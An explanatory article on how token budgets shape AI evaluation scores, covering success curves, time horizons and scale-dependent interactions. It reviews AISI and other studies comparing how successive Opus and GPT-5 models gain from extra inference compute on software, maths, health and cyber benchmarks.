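# Do newer AI models make better use of extra inference compute, and what does that mean for comparing model generations?

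## Token budgets and how success is measured against them

Inference compute, which many papers call test-time compute, is the computation an AI model uses while working on a task rather than during training. Evaluators usually count it in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, and most set a limit, called a token budget. Once a model has used up its budget, the attempt ends, and a task still unsolved counts as a failure. The published score therefore depends on the limit as well as the model, and the same limit may hold back one model more than another.

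The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, measured the effect in *More compute, more capability* (summer 2026). It estimated the length of cybersecurity task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes four times out of five. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the estimate was about 40 minutes for one recent model and about 2 hours for the strongest models of the time. With 50 million tokens, the estimates rose to about 4 hours and 14 hours. The gap grew from 80 minutes to 10 hours, but the ratio rose only from 3 to 3.5 because both estimates grew six- or sevenfold. These results leave open whether the stronger models made better use of the extra 47.5 million tokens or gained in proportion from a higher starting point, and at which budget the models should be compared.

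### Tokens, agents and runs

A language model by itself turns text into text. To let it act, developers wrap it in software, called a scaffold or harness, that gives it instructions, executes the commands it writes and returns the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) equates an agentic model with a language model plus a harness. The agent works in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and a command, the scaffold executes the command and adds the output to the record of the work so far, and the model reads the record and continues. Each pass through the loop is a turn. A run, which most papers call a "trajectory", is one independent attempt at one task, from start to stop. Because a model's output is partly random, two runs at the same task can end differently, so evaluators repeat each task several times.

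The loop also makes token counts grow quickly, because the model rereads the accumulated record at every turn, and a budget that covers both input and output counts those tokens each time. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI's broadest study of the subject, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) estimated that on one software benchmark 50 turns use about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns use about 16 million, more than thirty times as many.

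Their budgets include input tokens, output tokens and reasoning tokens (those a model writes while thinking, before it answers), and an unqualified "token budget" means one that counts all three. Other evaluators count differently. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) limits only reasoning and answer tokens. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) weights each input token by its price relative to an output token, because providers charge different rates for them. A budget of a million tokens can therefore allow much more work in one paper than in another.

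A model's context window limits how much it can read at once, not how many tokens it can use over a whole run. The smallest window in McFadyen and colleagues' study was 200,000 tokens. Longer runs rely on context compaction, in which the scaffold replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary. In the AISI setup, the model writes that summary itself whenever the context passes 130,000 tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, delays compaction until the window is 90% full. After compaction, the agent may have to rediscover whatever the summary leaves out.

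A model generation is one release in a developer's series. McFadyen and colleagues compared generations within two series, Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, using the same scaffold, prompts and budgets. All six models came out between May 2025 and March 2026, so the "older" and "newer" ones are less than a year apart.

### Why evaluators stop a run

An agent that has not solved its task can often keep trying, so evaluators have to decide when to stop it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives two reasons for a cap: it keeps tests affordable and comparable. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for any single run. At that average, running 71 tasks five times each (355 runs) costs about $3,500 per model for a single benchmark.

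Comparability can matter more than cost when setting a token budget. AISI limits its long-running series of cyber measurements to 2.5 million tokens per task, though it acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this understates what frontier models can do. Without the cap, the newest models in the series succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate the task length at which they begin to fail.

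Some evaluators limit clock time, turns or money instead of tokens. SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, has published results with caps of 50 to 250 turns, while *Beyond Success Rate* uses cost as its main limit. The choice affects comparisons because a time limit disadvantages slow models and a cost limit disadvantages expensive ones. Evaluators often don't report their limits. McFadyen and colleagues surveyed 61 published sources, including benchmark papers, developers' model reports and leaderboards, and found that 42 documented no token budget and 57 documented no cost cap. Readers can't tell whether these evaluations had no such limit or had one that went unreported.

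A success rate applies only to the configuration in which it was measured. The notation in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* makes the measured rate a function of the model, the protocol, the tasks, the information the model can see, the environment, the harness and the budget. The paper defines a budget as a maximum, so a run may use less.

### The success curve

One can avoid choosing a single budget by recording when each run succeeds. Let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens that run $i$ has consumed when it first succeeds. In McFadyen and colleagues' definition, the run counts as 0 before that point and as 1 from then on:

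$$S_i(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t < \kappa_i \\ 1 & \text{if } t \ge \kappa_i \end{cases}$$

A run that never succeeds stays at 0. The success curve is the mean over all $N$ runs, $S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i(t)$, which is the share of runs that have succeeded within $t$ tokens. On benchmarks that award partial marks, a run receives its best score once it reaches that score.

Take five invented runs of one agent at one task.

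| Run | First success | Result with a 2.5M cap | Result with a 50M cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8M tokens | success | success |
| B | 2M tokens | success | success |
| C | 6M tokens | failure | success |
| D | 30M tokens | failure | success |
| E | none by 50M tokens | failure | failure |
| Score | | 40% | 80% |

The curve stays at zero until 0.8 million tokens, where it rises to 20%. It reaches 40% at 2 million, 60% at 6 million and 80% at 30 million, then stays flat to the cap. An evaluator who stops every run at 2.5 million tokens can't distinguish between C, D and E, and knows only that none of them had succeeded by then. Statisticians call such observations censored. The standard example is a patient who is still alive when a medical study ends, so only a minimum survival time is known. Run E is still censored at 50 million tokens, because it might have succeeded at 60 million or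 might never have succeeded.

McFadyen and colleagues also ended a run when a second model judged that the agent had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. When the agent was told whether each submission was correct, the token budget ended about 39% of failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, but only about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. A larger budget alone could have changed little on SWE-Bench Pro, though a different stopping rule might have changed more.

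Researchers usually plot the curve on a logarithmic token axis, where each equal step multiplies the number of tokens by the same factor. The curve can never fall, because a run still counts as solved even if the agent later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. This overstates the performance of agents that cannot tell which of their answers is right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission in runs without feedback, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks.

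With this method, one set of long runs gives the score at every smaller budget, but those scores are valid only if the agent would have behaved the same way under the smaller cap. The agents in *Beyond Success Rate* do not know their token or cost budget, so they cannot pace themselves by it. An agent that knew it had only 2.5 million tokens might hurry and score higher than the first 2.5 million tokens of its long runs suggest.

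### Time horizons

A success rate of 60% means little to someone who does not know the tasks. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, therefore proposed to express capability in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on software tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted for each agent the equation

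$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the agent's probability of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $\beta$ is how steeply success declines as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and 0 into one half. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and the agent succeeds half the time, so $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the value of $t$ at which $p$ equals 0.8, and it is shorter than $h$. For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, it was shorter by a factor of four to six. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, so that ratio would put its 80% horizon between about 18 and 28 minutes.

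The horizon is a statistical estimate, expressed in the time tasks take humans, not the agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

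AISI applies the method to cyber tasks, mostly at an 80% success rate, and states the token budget as part of the result. For example, it estimated that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task it reports for the suite takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour horizon in the opening example is extrapolated from the fitted curve.

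### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on budgets and model generations comes from seven benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues ran the first five in the table and reused AISI's earlier data for the two cyber benchmarks. That data was gathered under a similar protocol with a partly different set of models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks used | Token cap per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | The agent carries out a technical job at a computer's command line, and automated tests check the result. | 86 | 10M |
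| SWE-Bench Pro | The agent changes the code of a real software project so that the benchmark's tests pass. | 100 | 30M |
| FrontierMath | The agent solves an expert-level mathematics problem and submits its answer as code for a program to verify. | 12 | 10M |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The model answers an expert question from one of many academic fields, without tools. | 100 | 5M |
| HealthBench Hard | The model responds to a difficult health conversation, and a second model marks the response against a rubric by physicians. | 100 | 10M |
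| AISI's capture-the-flag suite | The agent solves a self-contained security puzzle and proves it by finding a hidden "flag". | 71 | 50M |
| The Last Ones | The agent attempts a simulated attack on a corporate network and earns credit for each of 32 steps. | 1 | 100M |

Some of the samples are small. FrontierMath contributes only twelve problems, so each one is worth eight points, and The Last Ones is a single scenario, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The absolute scores on the five non-cyber benchmarks also should not be compared with public leaderboards, because they come from selected tasks and large budgets.

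### What evaluators knew before 2026

Researchers knew before 2026 that more inference compute raises scores. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let models attempt the same problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result of any system at the time was 43%. The share solved often rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, write out long chains of thought before they answer and so spend more compute within a single attempt.

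Agent evaluations nevertheless kept small caps, and for a time the results justified them. According to AISI, many earlier agents soon stopped improving because they lost track of the state of their work, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches, so a larger budget mostly added cost. The failed runs that Kwa and colleagues reviewed help explain why. In 12 of 31 failures, a GPT-4 model kept repeating an action that did not work, and another million tokens would have led to more repetition. OpenAI's later o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failures, but in 16 it gave up too early, leaving some of its budget unused.

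Some evaluators raised their token caps, including Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, which went from 100,000 to a million tokens during 2025. The assumption that even larger budgets would make little difference lasted until March 2026, when AISI and the security company Irregular reported that this was no longer true on cyber tasks for models released since November 2025.

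## What it means to use extra compute better

Making "better use of extra compute" can describe four different relations between two models' success curves, which plot success against token budget. When a recent model does well with 50 million tokens and its predecessor does not, the newer model's curve may be higher at every budget, rise above zero at a smaller budget, rise more steeply, or flatten later. Only a steeper rise or a later flattening means that the newer model gains more from additional tokens.

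### Four differences between two curves

A hypothetical older model succeeds in 10% of runs with 100,000 tokens, gains 10 percentage points from each tenfold increase in tokens, and stops improving at 10 million. The table compares it with four hypothetical newer models.

| Invented model | 100,000 tokens | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20 points |
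| Higher model | 30% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 20 points |
| Early starter | 20% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10 points |
| Steep model | 10% | 30% | 50% | 50% | 40 points |
| Late flattener | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 30 points |

The newer model scores 20 points higher than the older one at every token budget, but using a thousand times more tokens raises each model's score by 20 points.

The early starter reaches every score with a tenth of the tokens the older model needs. If both curves are straight lines on the logarithmic axis until they flatten, the early starter's onset (the budget at which success first exceeds 5%) is about 3,000 tokens instead of about 30,000. A customer who wants a 20% success rate could fairly call this better use of compute. But a customer who raises the budget from 1 million to 100 million tokens gets no increase in success rate.

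The steep model and the late flattener both start at the same score as the older model and gain more from extra compute. The steep model gains 20 points from each tenfold increase until it flattens. The late flattener gains the usual 10 points per tenfold increase but keeps gaining them after 10 million tokens.

Testing at one budget can't distinguish these cases. At 10 million tokens, the higher model and the steep model both score 50%, against the older model's 30%. Testing at two budgets can also mislead. Between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, the early starter improves from 0% to 10% while the older model stays at 0%. An evaluator who tested only those two budgets would conclude that the newer model gains more from extra compute, when it only starts improving at a smaller budget.

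McFadyen and colleagues summarise each measured curve with three numbers: success at the largest tested budget, onset, and the average slope after onset, in points per tenfold increase in tokens. They found that newer models tended to have an earlier onset on every benchmark, but whether they also had a steeper slope depended on the benchmark.

Progress at small budgets can lower the slope. Suppose an older model's score rises from 5% at 1 million tokens to 45% at 100 million, a slope of 20 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Its successor already scores 5% at 100,000 tokens and also scores 45% at 100 million. The successor never scores lower than the older model, yet its slope is only about 13, because the same 40-point gain is spread over three tenfold increases instead of two.

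A slope also needs an end point. To decide whether a curve has flattened by the token cap, McFadyen and colleagues look at what the last doubling of the budget added:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here $y$ is the score in percentage points, and dividing by $\log_{10} 2$, about 0.3, converts a gain per doubling into a gain per tenfold increase. A curve counts as flat if it gains less than 1 point per tenfold increase, which means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. This threshold is low enough that, in small samples, one or two successes in the second half of the budget make a curve count as still rising. Two are enough on the capture-the-flag suite, which has 355 runs, and one is enough on FrontierMath, which has 60 runs per model in each feedback condition.

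### Dependable returns and reliable models

The claim that newer models use extra compute "more reliably" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the gain from extra tokens varies less from one kind of task to another. For example, two models could each gain an average of 20 points across ten equally large groups of tasks when the budget grows tenfold, but one might gain between 15 and 25 points in every group while the other gains 100 points in two groups and nothing in the other eight. Someone paying for a larger budget on an unfamiliar kind of task would much rather have the model with the even gains.

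McFadyen and colleagues use "reliability" to mean the share of runs that succeed on tasks the model has solved at least twice. A model that solves such tasks in 95% of runs with 100,000 tokens is very reliable, but it has almost nothing to gain on them from a million. A model with 50% reliability may still benefit consistently from a larger budget, if its score rises a little on every kind of task. Evidence that newer models succeed more consistently at a large budget therefore doesn't by itself show that extra tokens help them more consistently.

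### The verdict can depend on the scale

Even with two complete curves, it may be unclear which model gained more. Suppose a larger budget raises an older model's success rate from 2% to 10% and a newer model's from 50% to 75%. The odds in the table are successes per failure, so 75% means odds of 3.

| Measure of the gain | Older model, 2% to 10% | Newer model, 50% to 75% | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
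| Points added | 8 | 25 | newer |
| Success rate multiplied by | 5 | 1.5 | older |
| Odds multiplied by | 5.4 | 3 | older |
| Failure rate divided by | 1.09 | 2 | newer |

All four rows describe the same four results, and none contains an error.

Psychologists ran into this problem in research on memory. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment in which recall falls further between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another, so that forgetting looks faster there. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (time) depends on another (the condition). But recall is only an indicator of what Loftus called the quality of the stored information. He drew four possible relations between that quality and the probability of recall. With the same recall data, forgetting was still faster in that condition under two of the relations,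 equally fast in both conditions under one, and slower under one.

In a study of success curves, "the newer model gains more from extra compute" is a claim that two factors, the model and the compute budget, interact. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) explain in *Buy three but get only two* why such claims can be ambiguous. Even if the two factors contribute separately to the underlying quantity, they can appear to interact when the relation between that quantity and the score is curved.

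Suppose, for instance, that using ten times as many tokens triples every model's odds of success. A model with a 2% success rate then rises to 5.8%, one at 50% rises to 75%, and one at 90% rises to 96.4%. The gains are roughly 4, 25 and 6 percentage points. They differ only because the models started at different success rates, since the extra compute tripled the odds for all three.

In *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (2011), Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues call an interaction removable if a change of scale that preserves the order of the scores can make it disappear. They found that psychologists often overlook whether an interaction is removable. Of 66 significant interactions in one journal's 2008 volume, only four were clearly impossible to remove by changing the scale. Only four of 100 students and academics recognised a removable interaction when shown one.

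If the curves cross, the interaction survives every such change of scale. For example, if an older model goes from 20% to 25% and a newer one from 10% to 40%, the newer model has overtaken the older, and stretching or squeezing the scale can't undo that. Crossing could also mean that more tokens help one model and harm the other, but that can't happen here because a cumulative success curve never falls.

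Curves that touch are nearly as informative. The steep model in the first table and the older model both score 10% at 100,000 tokens, and the steep model then pulls ahead, so it gains more on any scale. After 10 million tokens, the late flattener gains 10 points and the older model gains zero, which is still zero on any other scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues call these cases "borderline nonremovable" because they depend on a difference being exactly zero. A test that finds no significant difference doesn't establish that the difference is zero, especially near 0% or 100%, where small differences are hard to detect. A plateau is therefore strong evidence about two models only if the data show that the older one has stopped improving.

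The higher-scoring model and the older model gain the same number of points, but the older model's odds rise by a factor of 3.9 and the higher-scoring model's by only 2.3. Whether the two models gain equally therefore depends on whether the gain is measured in points or in odds.

Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest two precautions that also apply to AI evaluations. One is to repeat the analysis on several plausible scales and trust a pattern more if it holds on all of them. The other is to match the groups so that both start from the same score. An evaluator could find the budget at which each model reaches 10%, multiply both budgets by ten and compare the gains. But models matched on score may still differ in other ways. If the older model needs 1 million tokens to reach 10% and the newer one needs 100,000, the older model may already be working from a summary of its earlier steps when the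 comparison begins, while the newer one still has its full record.

### Floors, ceilings and the mix of tasks

A score can't go below 0% or above 100%, and near either end it changes little when ability changes. A model scoring near 0% may get much closer to solving hard tasks without solving any, and one scoring near 100% has few failures left to remove. Suppose extra tokens raise an older model's score on an easy benchmark from 60% to 85%, and a newer model's from 95% to 99%. The newer model's failure rate falls by a factor of 5, from 5% to 1%, while the older model's falls by a factor of less than 3, from 40% to 15%. Measured in points, though, the newer model seems to make poor use of the extra tokens, because it gains only 4 points while the older model gains 25.

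On The Last Ones, AISI's network-attack scenario, McFadyen and colleagues found that scores for both the oldest and the newest of the five models tested had levelled off by the compute cap, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability at a low score, while Mythos Preview, released seven months later, levelled off at a high but not perfect score.

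Comparisons in the middle of the range can also be distorted, because the slope there depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. Suppose tasks are sorted into difficulty grades, and ten times as many tokens let any model master one more grade. An older model moves from grade 1 to grade 2 and gains 5 points, because five of the benchmark's 100 tasks are grade 2. A newer model moves from grade 3 to grade 4 and gains 30 points, because thirty tasks are grade 4. Both models advanced by one grade, and a different selection of tasks could reverse which one gains more points.

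On a hard benchmark, where older models score near the floor and newer ones near the middle, newer models should show steeper curves even if every model responds equally to extra compute on some underlying scale. On a nearly solved benchmark, newer models should show flatter curves. Measuring the slope only after a model's score passes 5% removes the flattest stretch at the bottom, but not the whole effect. If extra tokens multiply the odds of success by the same factor at every point, a curve is still about five times as steep at 50% as at 5%.

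### Choosing a scale for the question

Percentage points are still a useful measure. Wagenmakers and colleagues accept an interaction as a description of the scores themselves, but object to treating it as a description of the process behind them. A company that wants to know how many more of its 1,000 tasks an agent will complete should use percentage points. If its tasks resemble the benchmark, a gain of 8 points means about 80 more completed tasks, and a gain of 25 points means about 250.

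Ratios of success rates matter to someone who needs only one success, can recognise it and can keep trying. Raising the success rate from 2% to 10% cuts the expected number of attempts from 50 to 10, while raising it from 50% to 75% cuts the number from 2 to about 1.3. However, each attempt may use more tokens under the larger budget.

Failure rates matter most when many steps must all succeed. A job with ten independent steps succeeds about 60% of the time if each step succeeds 95% of the time, and about 90% of the time if each step succeeds 99% of the time. A gain of only four percentage points per step therefore eliminates about three quarters of the failures.

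The size of the gain may not matter for a risk threshold. If an evaluator has decided that 20% success on some dangerous task calls for stronger safeguards, the larger budget doesn't change the decision for either model in the example, because the older one reaches only 10% and the newer one was already at 50%. It would change the decision for a third model that went from 15% to 25%, even though that model would gain less than the newer model in points and less than either model in odds. The decision depends on the score at the budget a real user could afford, and on how uncertain that score is.

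Claims about underlying ability are the hardest case, because no scale is obviously right. Log-odds are a common choice and time horizons are another, but a result on either is only as sound as the modelling assumptions behind that scale. The choice of scale can change the comparison. In AISI's estimates at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens, the larger budget lengthened the strongest models' time horizons by far more hours than the weaker model's, but by only slightly more doublings.

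### How many tokens the older model needs

Comparing curves horizontally avoids much of the trouble with the success scale. This means comparing how many tokens each model needs to reach a given score, rather than how far apart the models' scores are at a given budget. *Evaluating Forgetting Curves* (Loftus, 1985) proposed the same approach for memory, measuring how long performance takes to fall from one level to a lower one and calling forgetting slower when the fall takes longer.

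For a success rate $s$, let $T_{\text{old}}(s)$ and $T_{\text{new}}(s)$ be the smallest budgets at which the two models reach it. Their ratio,

$$R(s) = \frac{T_{\text{old}}(s)}{T_{\text{new}}(s)},$$

is the factor by which the older model needs more tokens. It doesn't depend on how one measures success, because two models with equal success rates also have equal odds and equal failure rates.

For the early starter in the first table, $R$ is 10 at every score both models reach, so the older model needs ten times as much compute to match the newer one. This does not hold for the steep model.

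| Success rate | Steep model | Older model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 320,000 tokens | 1 million | about 3 |
| 30% | 1 million | 10 million | 10 |
| 40% | about 3.2 million | not reached by 100 million | more than 30 |
| 50% | 10 million | not reached by 100 million | more than 10 |

The ratio grows with the score, so the newer model's advantage is larger on results that take more compute. "More than 30" and "more than 10" are both lower bounds, so the drop from one to the other does not mean that the advantage shrinks. The bound is weaker at 50% because the steep model needs more of the tested range to reach that score.

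The horizontal comparison also shows why a higher curve is easy to confuse with an earlier start, since raising a straight line has the same effect as moving it to the left. Up to 30%, the higher model looks the same as a model that needs a hundredth of the older one's tokens. Its later rise to 50% is the only evidence that it can do something the older model can't do at any tested budget.

Horizontal estimates become unstable where a curve is nearly flat. If the older model gains only 2 points per tenfold increase in tokens, a 1-point error in its measured success rate changes the estimated number of tokens by a factor of about 3. Ratios measured near a plateau therefore need wide error margins.

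If the older model doesn't catch up at any tested budget, it may still be improving slowly, or it may have stopped improving. A model that scores 30% at 100 million tokens and keeps gaining 10 points per tenfold increase would need 1 billion tokens to reach 40% and 10 billion to reach 50%. That is possible in principle but may cost more than the result is worth. If the model has stopped improving, a larger budget won't help unless something else changes too. A different setup might be enough, without a new model. McFadyen and colleagues treat weak gains as a property of their protocol and leave open whether other scaffolds, tools or ways of dividing the tokens would produce larger gains.

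## How newer and older models' success rises with budget

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published success curves for cyber tasks at budgets far above the usual ones. Each organisation used some of its own private tasks to test frontier models from before November 2025 and models released that month. AISI stopped each run at 50 million tokens, and Irregular at 1,000 turns. Both used context compaction.

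Larger budgets substantially raised success for both older and newer models, but newer models gained more. Recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than typical evaluations allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A 10-million-token cap would have hidden these successes, but the 8% figure can't be used to compare generations because it combines results from newer and older models.

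The success rates AISI measured rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore raised success about as much as going from 1.25 million to 2.5 million, but took twenty times as many extra tokens. AISI and Irregular also calculated the cost per success on difficult tasks, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. It fell as larger budgets produced the first solutions, then rose again. They had expected the later rise, because at some point most extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal error or met a problem it can't solve. The success rate can therefore keep rising after the cost per success has started to rise. With 1,000 turns, Irregular paid less than $1 per run on its easier challenges, up to $20 on most of the hard ones and nearly $100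 on a few.

Two organisations found the same pattern using different tasks and units, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one task set. But AISI warns that its samples were too small for precise success rates and that more runs could shift the curves and their plateaus. All the models used the same type of scaffold, which suggests the difference lies in the models, though AISI could not measure how much the scaffold contributed. It also left open whether the result holds outside cyber tasks.

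### Six models under one protocol

McFadyen and colleagues studied that question in June 2026. In their main experiment, the three Opus and three GPT-5 models attempted the same 398 tasks from the five non-cyber benchmarks, with caps between 5 million and 30 million tokens per run. Each model made five runs at each task in each of two feedback conditions. With feedback, the agent learned after every submission whether its answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and a fully correct answer ended the run. Without feedback, it learned only that its answer had been saved. The full design has 23,880 runs.

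All six models used a high reasoning setting, with at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call. They had a command line and Python on Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, and no tools on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in one run. Most of the summary figures average over the two feedback conditions, one in which agents were told when they had succeeded and one in which they were not.

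The reused capture-the-flag data cover ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, and the data for The Last Ones cover five. McFadyen and colleagues name the March study as one source for these runs, so the two AISI studies are not independent, and the capture-the-flag results in the second are not an independent replication of those in the first. The new evidence comes from the five other benchmarks.

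### What larger budgets add

McFadyen and colleagues first measured how much success occurs beyond the budgets that evaluators normally use. Because published limits come in different units, they converted the limits to tokens. For example, Terminal-Bench limits each task to between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours of clock time, so they counted the tokens their own runs had used by the time those limits would have applied.

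The table gives the average gain across the six models between the usual budget and the cap, starting from the highest published limit where limits vary. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Cap | Cap ÷ usual budget | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5M | 78 | 11.9 points | about 6 |
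| FrontierMath | 1M | 10M | 10 | 11.7 points | about 12 |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.4 | 1.3 points | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16M | 30M | 1.9 | 0.3 points | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10M | 625 | 0.3 points | about 0.1 |

Average success rose by nearly 12 points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but the gains varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues report a spread of ±11.0 points for FrontierMath and ±10.4 for Humanity's Last Exam. With twelve FrontierMath problems, a gain of 11.7 points equals about 1.4 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without, so a good part of it depended on the agent learning that an answer was wrong.

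HealthBench hardly responded at all. A budget 625 times larger than usual added a third of a point.

The gains on the two software benchmarks were also small, but their caps were less than twice the usual budgets. Terminal-Bench scores rose 1.3 points with less than half a doubling of the budget. If they kept rising at the same rate per doubling, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, not far from the 12 gained on FrontierMath. That projection is rough because it extends a small gain over a much larger range. SWE-Bench Pro scores rose little even in proportion to the extra tokens.

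### Why AISI also reports a gain of 25% on software

In its post about the same study, AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. The gains in the table are much smaller, at 1.3 and 0.3 points.

The figures are compatible because they start from different budgets. The table starts from the highest published limits, 7.3 million tokens for Terminal-Bench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the successful runs had already finished by then. AISI's post starts from 1 million tokens, when many of those runs were still in progress. AISI does not say whether the 25% is in percentage points or a relative increase. The average Terminal-Bench score at the cap was about 66%, so a relative increase of 25% would be about 13 points.

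The lower starting point is often more relevant to readers of public leaderboards. The median time limit on Terminal-Bench is 15 minutes, and few tasks get close to 3.3 hours. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs, the shortest limit, 10 minutes, corresponded to about 930,000 tokens. A leaderboard run of a typical Terminal-Bench task therefore stops much closer to 1 million tokens than to 7.3 million, and misses much more than 1.3 points of success. The same is true of a SWE-Bench Pro score with a limit of 50 turns instead of 250.

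All these gains are averages over models. They show which benchmarks reward larger budgets, but not whether newer models gain more than older ones.

### Where the curves flatten

Curves that flatten later would be one sign that newer models make better use of extra compute. The next table shows which curves were still rising at the cap. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as rising if it gains at least 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens.

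| Benchmark | Cap | Models still rising at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag suite | 50M | all ten |
| Terminal-Bench | 10M | all six |
| The Last Ones | 100M | three of five |
| FrontierMath | 10M | most later models, but not Opus 4 or GPT-5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5M | with feedback, Opus 4 and Opus 4.6; without it, only Opus 4.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30M | GPT-5 and GPT-5.2; Opus 4.5 only without feedback; Opus 4.6 only with it |
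| HealthBench | 10M | none |

FrontierMath shows the clearest difference between generations. The two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving while most later ones continued, although the split was weaker without feedback. If the older models have stopped, the newer ones gain more from extra tokens on any scale. But the evidence is weak. A curve counts as rising if the model had even one success between 5 million and 10 million tokens, so a single success may be all that separates a newer model that "kept rising" from an older one that "flattened".

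On Terminal-Bench and the capture-the-flag suite, no model's success rate flattened, so the budget caps were too low to show which model would flatten first. The other benchmarks show no consistent pattern by model generation. On SWE-Bench Pro, success rates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were still rising at the cap in both feedback conditions, while the newer GPT-5.4's was not. McFadyen and colleagues judged from the plots that the two older models would probably have flattened soon after the cap. On Humanity's Last Exam with feedback, the oldest and newest Opus models were still improving at the cap, but Opus 4.5, released between them, had flattened.

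### Whether newer models' curves are steeper

McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether release date predicts three features of a model's curve: its success at the cap, its onset and its slope after onset. They used Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$, which compares the models in pairs. If $C$ is the number of pairs in which the newer model has the higher value, $D$ the number in which it has the lower value, and $n$ the number of models, then without ties

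$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

$\tau$ is 1 if the newer model in every pair has the higher value, −1 if it has the lower value in every pair, and near 0 if release date doesn't predict the value. Six models make 15 pairs. If the newer model has the steeper slope in 12 pairs and the shallower slope in 3, $\tau$ is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6.

| Benchmark | Models | Success at the cap | Onset | Slope |
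|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag suite | 10 | 0.944 | −0.360 | 0.944 |
| Terminal-Bench | 6 | 0.867 | −0.467 | 0.600 |
| FrontierMath | 6 | 0.867 | −0.333 | 0.600 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 6 | 0.414 | −0.333 | 0.200 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6 | 0.733 | −0.467 | 0.067 |
| HealthBench | 6 | 0.067 | −0.467 | −0.067 |

Newer models reached higher success at the cap on every benchmark except HealthBench, where release date made almost no difference. The trend was weaker on SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to newer models solving more tasks and solving them more consistently.

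The negative correlations for onset mean that newer models tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets. None of the six correlations would be surprising by itself. If model age and onset were unrelated, six models with no ties would produce a correlation at least as strong as −0.467 about 27% of the time, and one at least as strong as −0.333 about 47% of the time. All six correlations are negative, which is some evidence of a trend, but five of them come from the same six models, so they aren't independent.

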